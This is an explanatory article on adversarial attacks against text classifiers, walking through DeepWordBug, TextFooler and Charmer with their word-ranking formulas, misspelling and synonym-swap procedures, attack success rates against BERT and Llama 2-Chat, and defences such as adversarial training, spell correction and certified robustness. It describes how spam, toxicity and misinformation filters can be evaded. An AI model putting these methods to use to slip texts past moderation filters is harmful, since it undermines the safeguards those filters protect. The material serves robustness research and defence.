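# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers and what adversarial training does about them

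## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam. An adversarial attack alters a text slightly so that the model misclassifies it, although a human reader would still classify it as before. Misspelling one word or swapping it for a synonym is sometimes enough. One of the main remedies is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on altered texts as well as, or instead of, the originals. It is hard to judge how well this works, because an attacker who fails with one kind of alteration can try another.

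### From a text to a probability

Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. It then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of numbers fixed during training. Word-level models have a limited dictionary, and as Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, explain, they typically map every word outside it to one shared "unknown" vector. A neural network combines the vectors into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

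$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the highest probability. With two classes, a single logit $z$ is enough. The probability of the positive class is then $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is above one half exactly when $z$ is above zero.

A made-up classifier shows the arithmetic. It sorts film reviews into positive and negative, nobody trained it, and its numbers are invented to keep the sums short. Its whole dictionary is this:

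| Word | Embedding |
|---|---|
| a | (0, 0) |
| great | (1.0, 0.5) |
| film | (0.1, 0) |
| fine | (0.2, 0.3) |
| terrific | (1.2, 0.6) |
| unknown | (0, 0) |

The logit is 3 times the sum of the first coordinates, minus the sum of the second coordinates, minus 1. For "a great film" the first coordinates add up to 1.1 and the second to 0.5, so the logit is 3.3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.8 and the probability of "positive" is 0.858.

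Real classifiers have far longer vectors and much more computation between the embeddings and the logit. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the words in order and carries a running state. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and a frequent target of attacks, mixes information between all the words over many layers. In the invented classifier, by contrast, "great" adds 2.5 to the logit whatever words surround it.

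### Filters with opponents

Spam filters of the early 2000s had the same additive form. A naive Bayes filter gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam than in legitimate mail and negative if it is less common. It adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers padded their emails with innocent words and broke up incriminating ones with stray punctuation, then moved on to new tricks once the filters caught up. The paper models this as a game in which each change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer, who looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that gets the message through. The spammer can only change the message so far, because it still has to sell the product.

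Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows everything about the filter. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that kind of assumption unrealistic and gave algorithms for learning enough about a linear filter to beat it. Their *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, published the same year, measured how many words a spammer needs to add to a message to get it through. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which also sums word weights but fits them differently. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. Words that are frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam worked much better. Adding about 112 of them was enough to get the median blocked spam past naive Bayes, and about 149 were enough for maximum entropy. An attacker who could also send test messages and see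 which ones got through needed only 29 words for naive Bayes and 9 for maximum entropy, but finding them took more than 60,000 test messages.

Lowd and Meek also tried a defence, an early form of adversarial training. The query-based attacks had cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. After retraining on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much attacked spam as they had ordinary spam before. But this retest used the same kinds of attack as the retraining. Whether the gain lasts depends on how fast spammers find new words, and Lowd and Meek could only "assume (and hope!)" that the filter would be faster.

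Some users want to get insults past toxicity filters. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) extracted more than 600,000 altered spellings that people had written online. Attacks using these spellings succeeded about 83% of the time against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa, a related model. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) mention in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* that even extra full stops and spaces lowered the scores from Perspective, Google's public toxicity-scoring service. People who fabricate news stories have the same motive to evade misinformation filters, and can keep rewording a story until it passes.

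### What counts as an adversarial example

Let $f$ be a classifier and $x$ a text with true label $y$ that $f$ classifies correctly. An altered text $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x') \neq y, \qquad d(x, x') \le \varepsilon, \qquad y(x') = y,$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance between texts, $\varepsilon$ is the limit on it, and $y(x')$ is the correct label of the altered text. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, give an example from a BERT-based sentiment classifier. The model rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, and "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100%.

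The first condition is easy to check. The second requires a stand-in for what a human would notice, so *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls $d$ a proxy. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) reverse the condition by requiring a minimum similarity. A separate model encodes both texts as vectors, and their cosine similarity must be at least 0.84.

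The third condition makes the model's answer a mistake. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) notes that an example misses its purpose if the "should-be" output changes along with the prediction. No program can reliably check whether the correct output has changed, so in practice attackers try to preserve the text's meaning and assume that the label then stays the same. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows how both steps can fail. Changing "summer's day" to "winter's day" in Shakespeare's sonnet replaces only one word but changes the meaning of the line. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning, but it changes the correct label if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English.

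Image classifiers were the first neural networks to be widely attacked this way, and images are easier to attack than text. An attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see, and can use the gradient, which gives the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, to choose which way to shift each one. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) points out that changes to text can't be hidden in this way, because a reader can see each one, and that words can't be shifted slightly along a gradient, because they are discrete.

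In the invented classifier, a small step along the gradient doesn't lead to a useful word substitution. The logit falls fastest when a word's vector moves against the direction (3, −1). A small step that way takes "great" from (1.0, 0.5) to about (0.9, 0.53), but no word has that vector. The nearest words are "great" itself and "terrific", and "terrific" would raise the logit to 2.3. Some training methods change embeddings this way without converting the result back to a word, but an attacker has to submit actual text.

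### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. For "a great film", that means having the whole table of embeddings and the formula for the logit. A black-box attacker can only send inputs, each of which counts as one query, and see the output. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), divides black-box attacks by what the model returns. In a score-based attack, the attacker gets the confidence score, here 0.858, and can tell that a change has helped even when the answer is still "positive". In a decision-based, or label-only, attack, the attacker gets only the word "positive" and learns nothing from a change until the answer flips. The spammers with test messages in Lowd and Meek's experiments were label-only attackers.

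Gao and colleagues argue that black-box attacks are more realistic than white-box attacks, because companies run their classifiers on their own servers. White-box tests remain useful as a worst case. An attacker can also combine the two approaches by training a substitute model, attacking it with full access, and sending the resulting texts to the real target.

Score-based attackers use changes in a model's confidence score to guide their search. If the model reports nearly 100% confidence for almost every input, the score gives them little guidance, even though the model may be no harder to fool. This is a problem of calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

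### The four parts of an attack

Researchers have published dozens of seemingly different attacks on text models. TextAttack, a software library by Morris and colleagues, expresses 16 of them with the same four parts. A goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded, which can mean getting the model to predict any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or one particular class (a targeted attack). Constraints rule out changes that stray too far from the original text. A transformation generates candidate changes, and a search method determines which ones to try and in what order.

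Three attacks written out this way:

| | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong class, or a chosen one | Any wrong class | Any wrong class |
| Constraints | Number of character edits | Word-vector distance, part of speech, sentence similarity | Share of words changed, word-vector distance, fit with the context |
| Transformation | Insert, delete, swap or substitute characters | Swap in a neighbouring word | Swap in a neighbouring word |
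| Search | Most important words first | Most important words first | Genetic algorithm |

DeepWordBug, by Gao and colleagues, misspells words, while TextFooler, from 2019, replaces them with synonyms. The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues also replaces words. It keeps a population of altered texts, recombines those that have lowered the model's confidence most, and mutates the results. TextFooler and the genetic attack both choose replacements near the original word in a space of word vectors adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

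Separating an attack's search method from its constraints can help explain why one attack outperforms another. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than the genetic attack's because its constraints were looser. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches identical constraints, the genetic search did better.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form. They wrote it for images. For text it becomes

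$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of labelled texts, and $S(x)$ for the set of permitted versions of $x$. The loss $L$ is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. It is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, which gives "a great film" a loss of 0.153. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted version with the highest loss, and in the outer minimisation, the developer chooses parameters that keep this highest loss low on average.

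If the worst loss is small for every text, no permitted change can fool the model. That guarantee covers only $S(x)$, so a model trained against synonym swaps may still fail on misspellings. It also requires the true maximum, which is impractical to find by brute force. If an attacker may replace up to 13 words in a 44-word news item, with 50 candidates for each, there are more than $10^{32}$ possible texts. In practice the inner step is a heuristic search, and the trained model's robustness depends on how strong the attacks found by that search are.

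In the simplest version, adversarial data augmentation, developers generate adversarial texts once, add them to the training set and retrain the model. Alzantot and colleagues tried this with 1,000 adversarial film reviews. The new model classified almost all of those 1,000 correctly, but the attack worked as well as before on test reviews. They attributed this to the variety of changes their attack can make. Based on the formula, the attack may also have kept working because the 1,000 texts were chosen to fool the old parameters, and after retraining the attacker searches for texts that fool the new ones. To address this, TextAttack's training routine periodically regenerates its adversarial texts.

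### Measuring robustness

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test texts correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker then alters those 90 texts and makes the model misclassify 60 of them, leaving 30 correct. Accuracy under attack is 30%, and the attack success rate is 60/90, or 66.7%. The success rate excludes the 10 texts that the model misclassified before the attack. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) follows this convention so that a model's ordinary errors do not distort the measurement.

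Having all three numbers helps because the success rate alone can make a weaker classifier look more robust. A second model that gets only 60 texts right and misclassifies 30 of them under attack also has an accuracy under attack of 30%, but the success rate against it is just 50%. Names also vary between papers. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) reports "adversarial accuracy", defined as 100 minus the attack success rate. With the success rate counted as above, the first model would have an adversarial accuracy of 33.3%, compared with an accuracy under attack of 30%.

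Li and colleagues attacked a BERT model that sorts news texts from the standard AG News dataset by topic. The model's clean accuracy was 94.5%. TextFooler reduced it to 19.1%, with an attack success rate of 79.6% and an average of 317 queries per text. The query count also measures robustness, since a model that takes more queries to fool requires more work from the attacker.

All of these figures depend on what the attacker is allowed to do, and tighter limits make any model look more robust. Li and colleagues allowed at most 50 candidates per word, changes to at most 30% of the words in a news item, and 50 queries per word of text, or 2,200 for a 44-word item. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* set no query limit and noted that the field had no established protocol.

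Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker limited to the same changes, because a better search could fool the model on more texts. NIST describes a history of defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It counts only the texts that the model classifies correctly and for which someone has proved that no permitted change alters the answer. If such a proof covered 12 of the 100 texts in the example, the first model's accuracy against the best possible attacker would be between 12% and 30%.

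## DeepWordBug: misspelling the words that matter most

DeepWordBug is a score-based black-box attack that Gao and colleagues designed in 2018. It ranks the words of a text by their effect on the classifier's prediction, then misspells them, starting from the top. Many classifiers at the time relied on a fixed dictionary of whole words and discarded misspelled words because they weren't in it. This weakness has mostly disappeared because newer models break unfamiliar words into pieces, but misspellings still fool those models, for a somewhat different reason.

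### Ranking the words

Let $F(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction when it reads the words $x_1$ to $x_n$. Gao and colleagues tried four measures of how important the word $x_i$ is. The replace-1 score compares the full text with a copy in which "unknown" stands in for the word:

$$\mathrm{R1S}(x_i) = F(x_1, \ldots, x_i, \ldots, x_n) - F(x_1, \ldots, \text{unknown}, \ldots, x_n)$$

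The temporal head score uses only the text up to the word, and the temporal tail score only the text from the word onwards:

$$\mathrm{THS}(x_i) = F(x_1, \ldots, x_i) - F(x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

$$\mathrm{TTS}(x_i) = F(x_i, \ldots, x_n) - F(x_{i+1}, \ldots, x_n)$$

The combined score adds the two, with a weight $\lambda$ that the attacker chooses:

$$\mathrm{CS}(x_i) = \mathrm{THS}(x_i) + \lambda\,\mathrm{TTS}(x_i)$$

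In the invented classifier, replacing "great" with "unknown" takes 2.5 off the logit of "a great film". The probability of "positive" drops from 0.858 to 0.332, so the replace-1 score of "great" is 0.526. Replacing "film" lowers the probability by only 0.041. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores are:

| Word | Replace-1 | Head | Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| great | 0.526 | 0.549 | 0.526 | 1.075 |
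| film | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.063 | 0.103 |

"Great" ranks first under all four scores because each word in this classifier adds a fixed amount to the logit. In an LSTM, the rankings can differ. For example, the head score for "not" can't reflect how it reverses a later "great", because the score uses only the words up to "not".

The scoring takes few queries. Replace-1 needs one for the original text and one for each word, or 41 for a 40-word news item.

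### Misspelling them

DeepWordBug has four ways to misspell a word. It can swap two neighbouring letters ("artist" becomes "artsit"), substitute a random letter ("arxist"), delete one ("artst") or insert one ("articst"). The attacker's budget $\varepsilon$ is a limit on the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A swap costs 2 and the other edits cost 1. The algorithm is short:

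1. Score every word in the text.
2. Sort the words from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Misspell the top word and add the cost to a running total.
4. Move down the list, misspelling each word, until the total reaches $\varepsilon$.

The algorithm doesn't query the model after the first step, so it doesn't rescore the remaining words after a change or stop when the prediction flips.

Swapping two letters turns "a great film" into "a graet film". The invented classifier has no entry for "graet", so it uses the "unknown" vector, and the probability falls to 0.332. This changes the prediction to "negative", although a person still reads "great". "Grat" and "grreat" would have given the same result, because the classifier has no entry for them either. Against a dictionary model, the replace-1 score therefore exactly predicts the effect of the first edit, and the choice of misspelling hardly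 matters.

A misspelling can accidentally produce another word in the dictionary. Gao and colleagues consider this unlikely, since there are about 8 billion seven-letter strings and a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words. The argument is weaker for short words, since "film" is one letter away from both "fill" and "firm". Such accidents can change a text's meaning. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites work in which changing one letter turned a word into another, so an image generator drew a different object.

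A character-level model treats each character as a token, so misspelling a word does not put it outside the model's vocabulary. Against these models, DeepWordBug replaces important letters with spaces, so "could" becomes "co ld".

### Eight datasets and thirty edits

Gao and colleagues attacked two classifiers on eight datasets, which covered news topics, product and business reviews, encyclopedia entries, questions and answers, and spam. One was a word-level LSTM that read each text in both directions. The other was a character-level convolutional neural network, or CNN, which slides small filters along the text. They allowed at most 30 edits per text. For comparison, they also tried choosing words at random and choosing them by the size of the gradient, which requires white-box access. The table shows the mean loss of accuracy across the datasets as a share of the original accuracy.

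| How the attack chose what to change | Word-level LSTM | Character-level CNN |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Gradient | 16.5% | 22.1% |
| Replace-1 score | 63.0% | 48.6% |
| Temporal head score | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Temporal tail score | 68.1% | 31.8% |
| Combined score | 64.4% | 30.4% |

The headline losses of about 68% and 48% come from the best score for each model. Replace-1 is probably the best choice for someone who has to pick one score in advance, because it is close to the top on the LSTM and well ahead on the CNN.

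One of the published gradient results is wrong. For the LSTM on AG's News, the paper reports that accuracy fell from 90.5% to 48.5%, a relative loss of 46%, but gives the loss as 10.13%. The same figure appears in the row below, where it matches the accuracies, so it may be a copying error. If the accuracies are right, the gradient's mean loss on the LSTM is about 21%, not 16.5%, which is still far below the mean loss with any of the four scores.

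The attacker that used gradients did worse, even though it had more information, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a word's vector, while a misspelling replaces the whole vector. In the invented classifier, the gradient is the same for "a", "great" and "film", so it can't be used to rank them.

Thirty edits can change a large share of a short text. Gao and colleagues note that emails in the Enron spam dataset average 190 words, so 30 misspellings affect 16% of the words. News items in AG's News average 41 words, so 30 misspellings affect nearly three quarters of the text. However, Gao and colleagues also found that the classifier mislabeled many texts after as few as five edits.

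About 70% of the "unknown" tokens in the Enron spam dataset occur in spam, so the model treats a misspelling as evidence of spam. Gao and colleagues concluded that their attack was better at making legitimate email look like spam than the reverse, which is the opposite of what a spammer needs. Random misspellings cut the LSTM's accuracy on this dataset from 96.4% to 67.8%, but had little effect on most of the other datasets. Rejecting uncertain predictions would not have helped much, because the model was more than 90% confident in its wrong answer on about 90% of the Enron texts where the attack succeeded.

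Texts misspelled to fool one LSTM also fooled others. Gao and colleagues tested this on unidirectional and bidirectional LSTMs, with embeddings trained from scratch or taken from GloVe, a public set of word vectors. Accuracy fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. All the models were word-level, so a misspelling missing from one model's dictionary was probably missing from the others'. Changing the dictionary size from 5,000 to 20,000 words made little difference for the same reason.

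### Retraining and spell-checking

Gao and colleagues tried two defences. For the first, they generated 20,000 adversarial samples from part of the training data and trained the model on these samples and their originals for 10 epochs, or passes through the data. Accuracy on adversarial samples rose from about 12% to 62%, and accuracy on unaltered text fell slightly.

DeepWordBug produced both the training and the test samples, so the 62% measures how well the model learned to cope with DeepWordBug. Some of that gain should carry over to other misspellings, since a word-level model receives them all as "unknown". That reason doesn't apply to a synonym attack, which replaces an important word with another word the model knows. Retraining also can't recover information that is lost when a word isn't in the dictionary. The invented classifier has no entry for "dreadful", so "a graet film" and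 "a dreadful film" are the same input to it, and no choice of parameters can get both right. In a longer review, the model could use the other words.

The second defence was a standard spelling corrector, which cleaned up each text before the LSTM read it. The model's clean accuracy was 88.45%.

| Edit to each selected word | Accuracy under attack | With the corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two letters | 14.8% | 77.3% |
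| Substitute one letter | 12.3% | 74.9% |
| Delete one letter | 14.1% | 62.4% |
| Insert one letter | 12.3% | 82.1% |
| Substitute two letters | 11.9% | 54.5% |
| Delete two letters | 14.3% | 33.7% |

Random guessing among four classes would score 25%, so two deletions per word undid most of the corrector's benefit. Even the better results overstate how well the defence works, because Gao and colleagues reused texts that DeepWordBug had generated against the uncorrected model. An attacker who could query the model with its corrector could search for misspellings that the corrector gets wrong.

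### Whether people can still read the result

A misspelled text keeps its correct label only if readers can still understand it, but Gao and colleagues did not test this with readers. They relied on *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006), citing a reading slowdown of around 11% for words with swapped letters.

That figure applies to the mildest condition in the study. Thirty students read sentences in which about 40% of the words had two letters swapped. Their reading speed fell from a normal 255 words a minute to 227 when the swaps involved inner letters, 189 at the ends of words and 163 at the beginnings, and half of the students reported a few words they could not understand. DeepWordBug's main LSTM results come from replacing one letter in a word, which Rayner and colleagues did not test in their own experiment. They do describe earlier research on substituted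 letters, which at least doubled reading time and usually reduced comprehension. Most of the examples from that research replace two letters in a word ("prkylem" for "problem"). The only one-letter example, "qroblem", illustrates a condition in which reading took 2.5 times as long as normal. One of DeepWordBug's published spam examples contains the phrase "the east texma gsa ststem tp hte caethage", which is a good deal harder to read than words with a few inner letters swapped.

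Lighter edits are more likely to preserve a text's meaning. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, checked 50 film reviews that had fooled a classifier after small changes to inner letters, and found that 48 kept their sentiment. But readers can notice a change and still understand the text. Laatyaoui and Saber (2026), in *Adversarial examples in Arabic language*, used DeepWordBug's combined score to pick words in Arabic book reviews, then replaced a letter with a similar-sounding one or added a letter that Arabic writers often add by mistake. Native speakers with 15 seconds per review spotted 44% of the one-letter changes. These natural-looking errors also did less damage, with five per review lowering a BERT classifier's accuracy from 74.1% to 69.2%.

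### Models that read pieces of words

BERT and most later language models use subword tokenisers, which keep common words whole and split rarer ones into pieces. *Adv-BERT* (2020) gives the example of "robustness", which BERT splits into "robust" and "ness". The typo "robustnesss" becomes "robust", "ness" and "s", which keeps both original pieces. But many typos do more harm. When *CharBERT* (2020) removed one random letter from each noun in a dataset, about 78% of the nouns turned into completely different pieces.

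Even typos that aren't chosen to fool the model do considerable damage. According to *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), substituting a single character disturbs the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropping a word. On a sentence similarity test with random character noise, a character-level model kept 70% of its normal performance, while three subword models kept 49 to 55%.

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) isolated the tokeniser's effect by training 14 language models that differed only in their tokenisers. A model that read raw bytes lost 4% of its accuracy on English questions with spelling and grammar mistakes, against an average of 11%. On English text with typos, scanning errors and similar noise, it did little better than average, losing 14% against 15%. Making the models larger helped only a little: with the same tokeniser, the average loss across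 all kinds of changes was 26% for models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 22% for one with 7 billion.

The models rank differently when an attacker picks the typo. Pruthi and colleagues tried the permitted one-letter edits to the inner letters of longer words until one changed the prediction. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 90.3% to 45.8%, and that of a character-level LSTM from 70.3% to 32.6%. A word-level LSTM fell only from 79.2% to 58.6%, which made it the most accurate of the three under attack. Nearly every misspelling of "great" gives a word-level model the same input, so the attacker gets one attempt per word. A subword or character-level model receives a different input for each misspelling, so the attacker has many chances to find one that changes the prediction.

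DeepWordBug doesn't take advantage of this, since it makes a random typo and moves on, but it still works on fairly recent models. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of models that judge long answers to questions, DeepWordBug changed 25% of the predictions of a classifier based on ModernBERT, an updated relative of BERT, while the synonym attack TextFooler changed 15.6%. The misspelled texts also lowered the performance of the large language model GPT-4o by about a tenth.

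### Recognising the intended word

Pruthi and colleagues' defence places a separate word recogniser before the classifier to correct misspellings. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and the letters between in no particular order, so swapping two inner letters doesn't change the representation. An LSTM then uses the surrounding words to predict the correct spelling. When the recogniser can't identify a word, it can leave the word unchanged, pass it to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or replace it with a neutral word such as "a".

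They compared these options with two kinds of training. One added randomly misspelled reviews to the training set. The other was adversarial training that kept generating new samples against the updated model until its accuracy under attack stopped improving. These are BERT's accuracies on film reviews:

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
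| Training on random misspellings | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Recogniser, word passed through | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, second recogniser | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

In Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training raised accuracy by barely a point against one edit and lowered it against two, whereas accuracy jumped to 62% in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Pruthi and colleagues found that their models fitted the training data well but failed when the attack hit words that had not come up in training. The two experiments also used different models and attacks, so the gap has more than one possible cause. Unlike a dictionary model, a subword model can't treat all misspellings alike, and Pruthi and colleagues' attacker searched through every permitted edit.

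The recogniser with the second vocabulary was the most accurate, getting 6.9% of misspelled words wrong compared with 10.6% for the neutral-word version. Yet the neutral-word version gave the best protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by what they call sensitivity:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\text{distinct inputs that reach the classifier}}{\text{misspelled versions of } s}\right]$$

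Here $s$ is a sentence, and the average is over many sentences. With BERT as the classifier, sensitivity was 30.3% when unrecognised words were left unchanged and 11.3% when a neutral word replaced them. Using the neutral word discards information but removes most of the attacker's choices, much as the "unknown" vector does in a word-level model.

### Choosing the exact character

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Charmer, an attack that searches for the most damaging edit. It tests every position in the text, including the gaps between characters, by inserting a space (or removing an existing one) and measuring the change in the model's loss. It keeps the 20 most promising positions, tries every available character in each, and makes the single edit that raises the loss most. Then it scores all the positions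 again. For a 100-character sentence and an alphabet of 60 characters, each edit takes about 1,400 queries, whereas DeepWordBug needs about 20 for the whole sentence.

The extra queries raise the success rate and reduce the number of edits. The table includes SST-2, a dataset of short film-review extracts, and Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The researchers used a faster version of Charmer for Llama 2.

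| Target | DeepWordBug: success rate (average edits) | Charmer: success rate (average edits) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG's News | 60.5% (11.8) | 98.5% (3.7) |
| BERT, SST-2 | 81.4% (3.7) | 100% (1.5) |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, SST-2 | 50.8% (5.2) | 95.5% (2.6) |

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran Charmer against Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser and against *Robust Encodings* (2020), a defence that groups similar words and shows the classifier only the group. The original tests of both defences had assumed an attacker who edits each word at most once, leaves first and last letters alone, skips words of fewer than four letters and uses only lowercase English letters. Under those rules, Charmer succeeded on 70.3% of texts against the recogniser and 0.96% against the encodings. Without the rules, it succeeded on every text against both defences. Lifting only the lowercase rule let the attacker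 insert spaces and punctuation, which raised the success rate against the encodings to 98.1%. A space inside a word creates two words with new first and last letters, which is hard for this kind of defence to handle.

Rayner and colleagues found that readers struggled most when a word's first letters were moved, which is a reason for some of these rules. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that an attacker can make one word unreadable if the sentence keeps its meaning. They measured whether the meaning was kept with a sentence-similarity model, which is weaker evidence than asking people.

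Adversarial training worked better with Charmer than it did for Pruthi and colleagues. Training BERT on one-edit Charmer attacks cut the success rate of such attacks on SST-2 from 64.0% to 20.3%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.2%. The training did not protect against TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms and whose success rate stayed at 95.2%.

A proof of robustness would hold whichever search an attacker used. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained convolutional classifiers whose output can change only by a limited amount with each character edit. If the top class's score leads by a large enough margin, no combination of edits up to a given number can change the prediction. On AG's News, their certified accuracy was 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two.

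## TextFooler and other synonym-substitution attacks

TextFooler replaces the words that matter most to a classifier with near-synonyms. The replacements are real words, so a spelling corrector does not catch them. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) presented TextFooler as a simple baseline. Many later attacks follow the same basic steps but change how they rank words, how they search for substitutions, or where they get the replacement words.

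### How TextFooler picks a replacement

TextFooler is a score-based black-box attack, and like DeepWordBug it starts by ranking the words. It deletes each word $w_i$ from the text $X$ and records how far the probability of the correct class $y$ falls. If the deletion changes the prediction to another class $\bar{y}$, it adds the rise in that class's probability:

$$I_i = \begin{cases} F_y(X) - F_y(X_{\setminus i}) & \text{if the prediction stays } y \\ F_y(X) - F_y(X_{\setminus i}) + F_{\bar{y}}(X_{\setminus i}) - F_{\bar{y}}(X) & \text{if it changes to } \bar{y} \end{cases}$$

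Deleting "great" from "a great film" flips the invented classifier's prediction, so both terms count toward the word's score. Each term equals the word's replace-1 score of 0.526, so "great" scores about 1.05, while "film" still scores 0.041.

TextFooler then drops very common words such as "the" and works down the list, treating each word as follows:

1. Collect up to 50 words whose vectors, in the attacker's own synonym-adjusted set, have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original word's vector.
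2. Remove candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text, and use a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to compare the meaning before and after. Discard the candidate if the similarity is too low.
4. Send the surviving texts to the target. If any of them fools it, return the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the correct class's probability most and go on to the next word.

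This is a greedy search, because it never returns to a word it has already replaced. Jin and colleagues describe step 3 as a comparison with the original text, but their pseudocode compares each candidate with the latest altered version. Under the pseudocode's rule, several small changes could each pass while their combined effect on the meaning grew.

### Why the candidate list matters

Suppose the attacker runs this attack on the invented classifier and uses the same word vectors as the classifier. Three words are close enough to "great": "terrific" (similarity 1.00), "film" (0.89) and "fine" (0.87). The part-of-speech filter removes "film". "A terrific film" has a logit of 2.3, so the classifier becomes more confident that the review is positive. "A fine film" has a logit of −0.4, which flips the answer to "negative", although "fine" is still praise. The attack takes six queries: one for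 the original text, three for the deletions and two for the candidates.

If the attacker raises the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.9, "fine" drops off the list, leaving "terrific" as the only candidate for "great" and no candidates for "film". No search method can then fool the classifier on this text, so its accuracy under attack rises from 0% to 100% even though the classifier hasn't changed. The genetic attack, which limits the distance between vectors to 0.5, would also fail here, because "fine" is 0.82 away from "great".

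Measured success rates also depend on the similarity cut-off. In Jin and colleagues' results for BERT on AG's News, TextFooler's success rate works out at 86.7%, but the altered texts had an average similarity of only 0.57 to the originals. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, counted an attack as successful only if the similarity was above 0.8, and TextFooler's success rate against their BERT model on the same dataset was 65.2%.

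### Results on five datasets

Jin and colleagues attacked a word-level CNN, a word-level LSTM and BERT, using 1,000 test texts from each of five datasets. The first three columns of figures give accuracy before and after the attack, and the last two are for BERT.

| Dataset (average words) | CNN | LSTM | BERT | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, film-review sentences (20) | 78.0% → 2.8% | 80.7% → 3.1% | 86.0% → 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
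| IMDB, full film reviews (215) | 89.2% → 0.0% | 89.8% → 0.3% | 90.9% → 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp, business reviews (152) | 93.8% → 1.1% | 96.0% → 2.1% | 97.0% → 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News (43) | 91.5% → 1.5% | 91.3% → 3.8% | 94.2% → 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news (885) | 96.7% → 15.9% | 94.0% → 16.4% | 97.8% → 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

BERT held up best on every dataset but still lost most of its accuracy. The attack changed about 13 words in an average IMDB review and nine or ten in a news item of 43 words. It also cut BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0% on SNLI, where the model has to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. This took 60 queries per text.

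Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a real article look fake but much harder to make a fake one look real, so the fake-news classifiers kept the most accuracy. An actual attacker would want to do the harder of the two, as was also true of DeepWordBug on spam.

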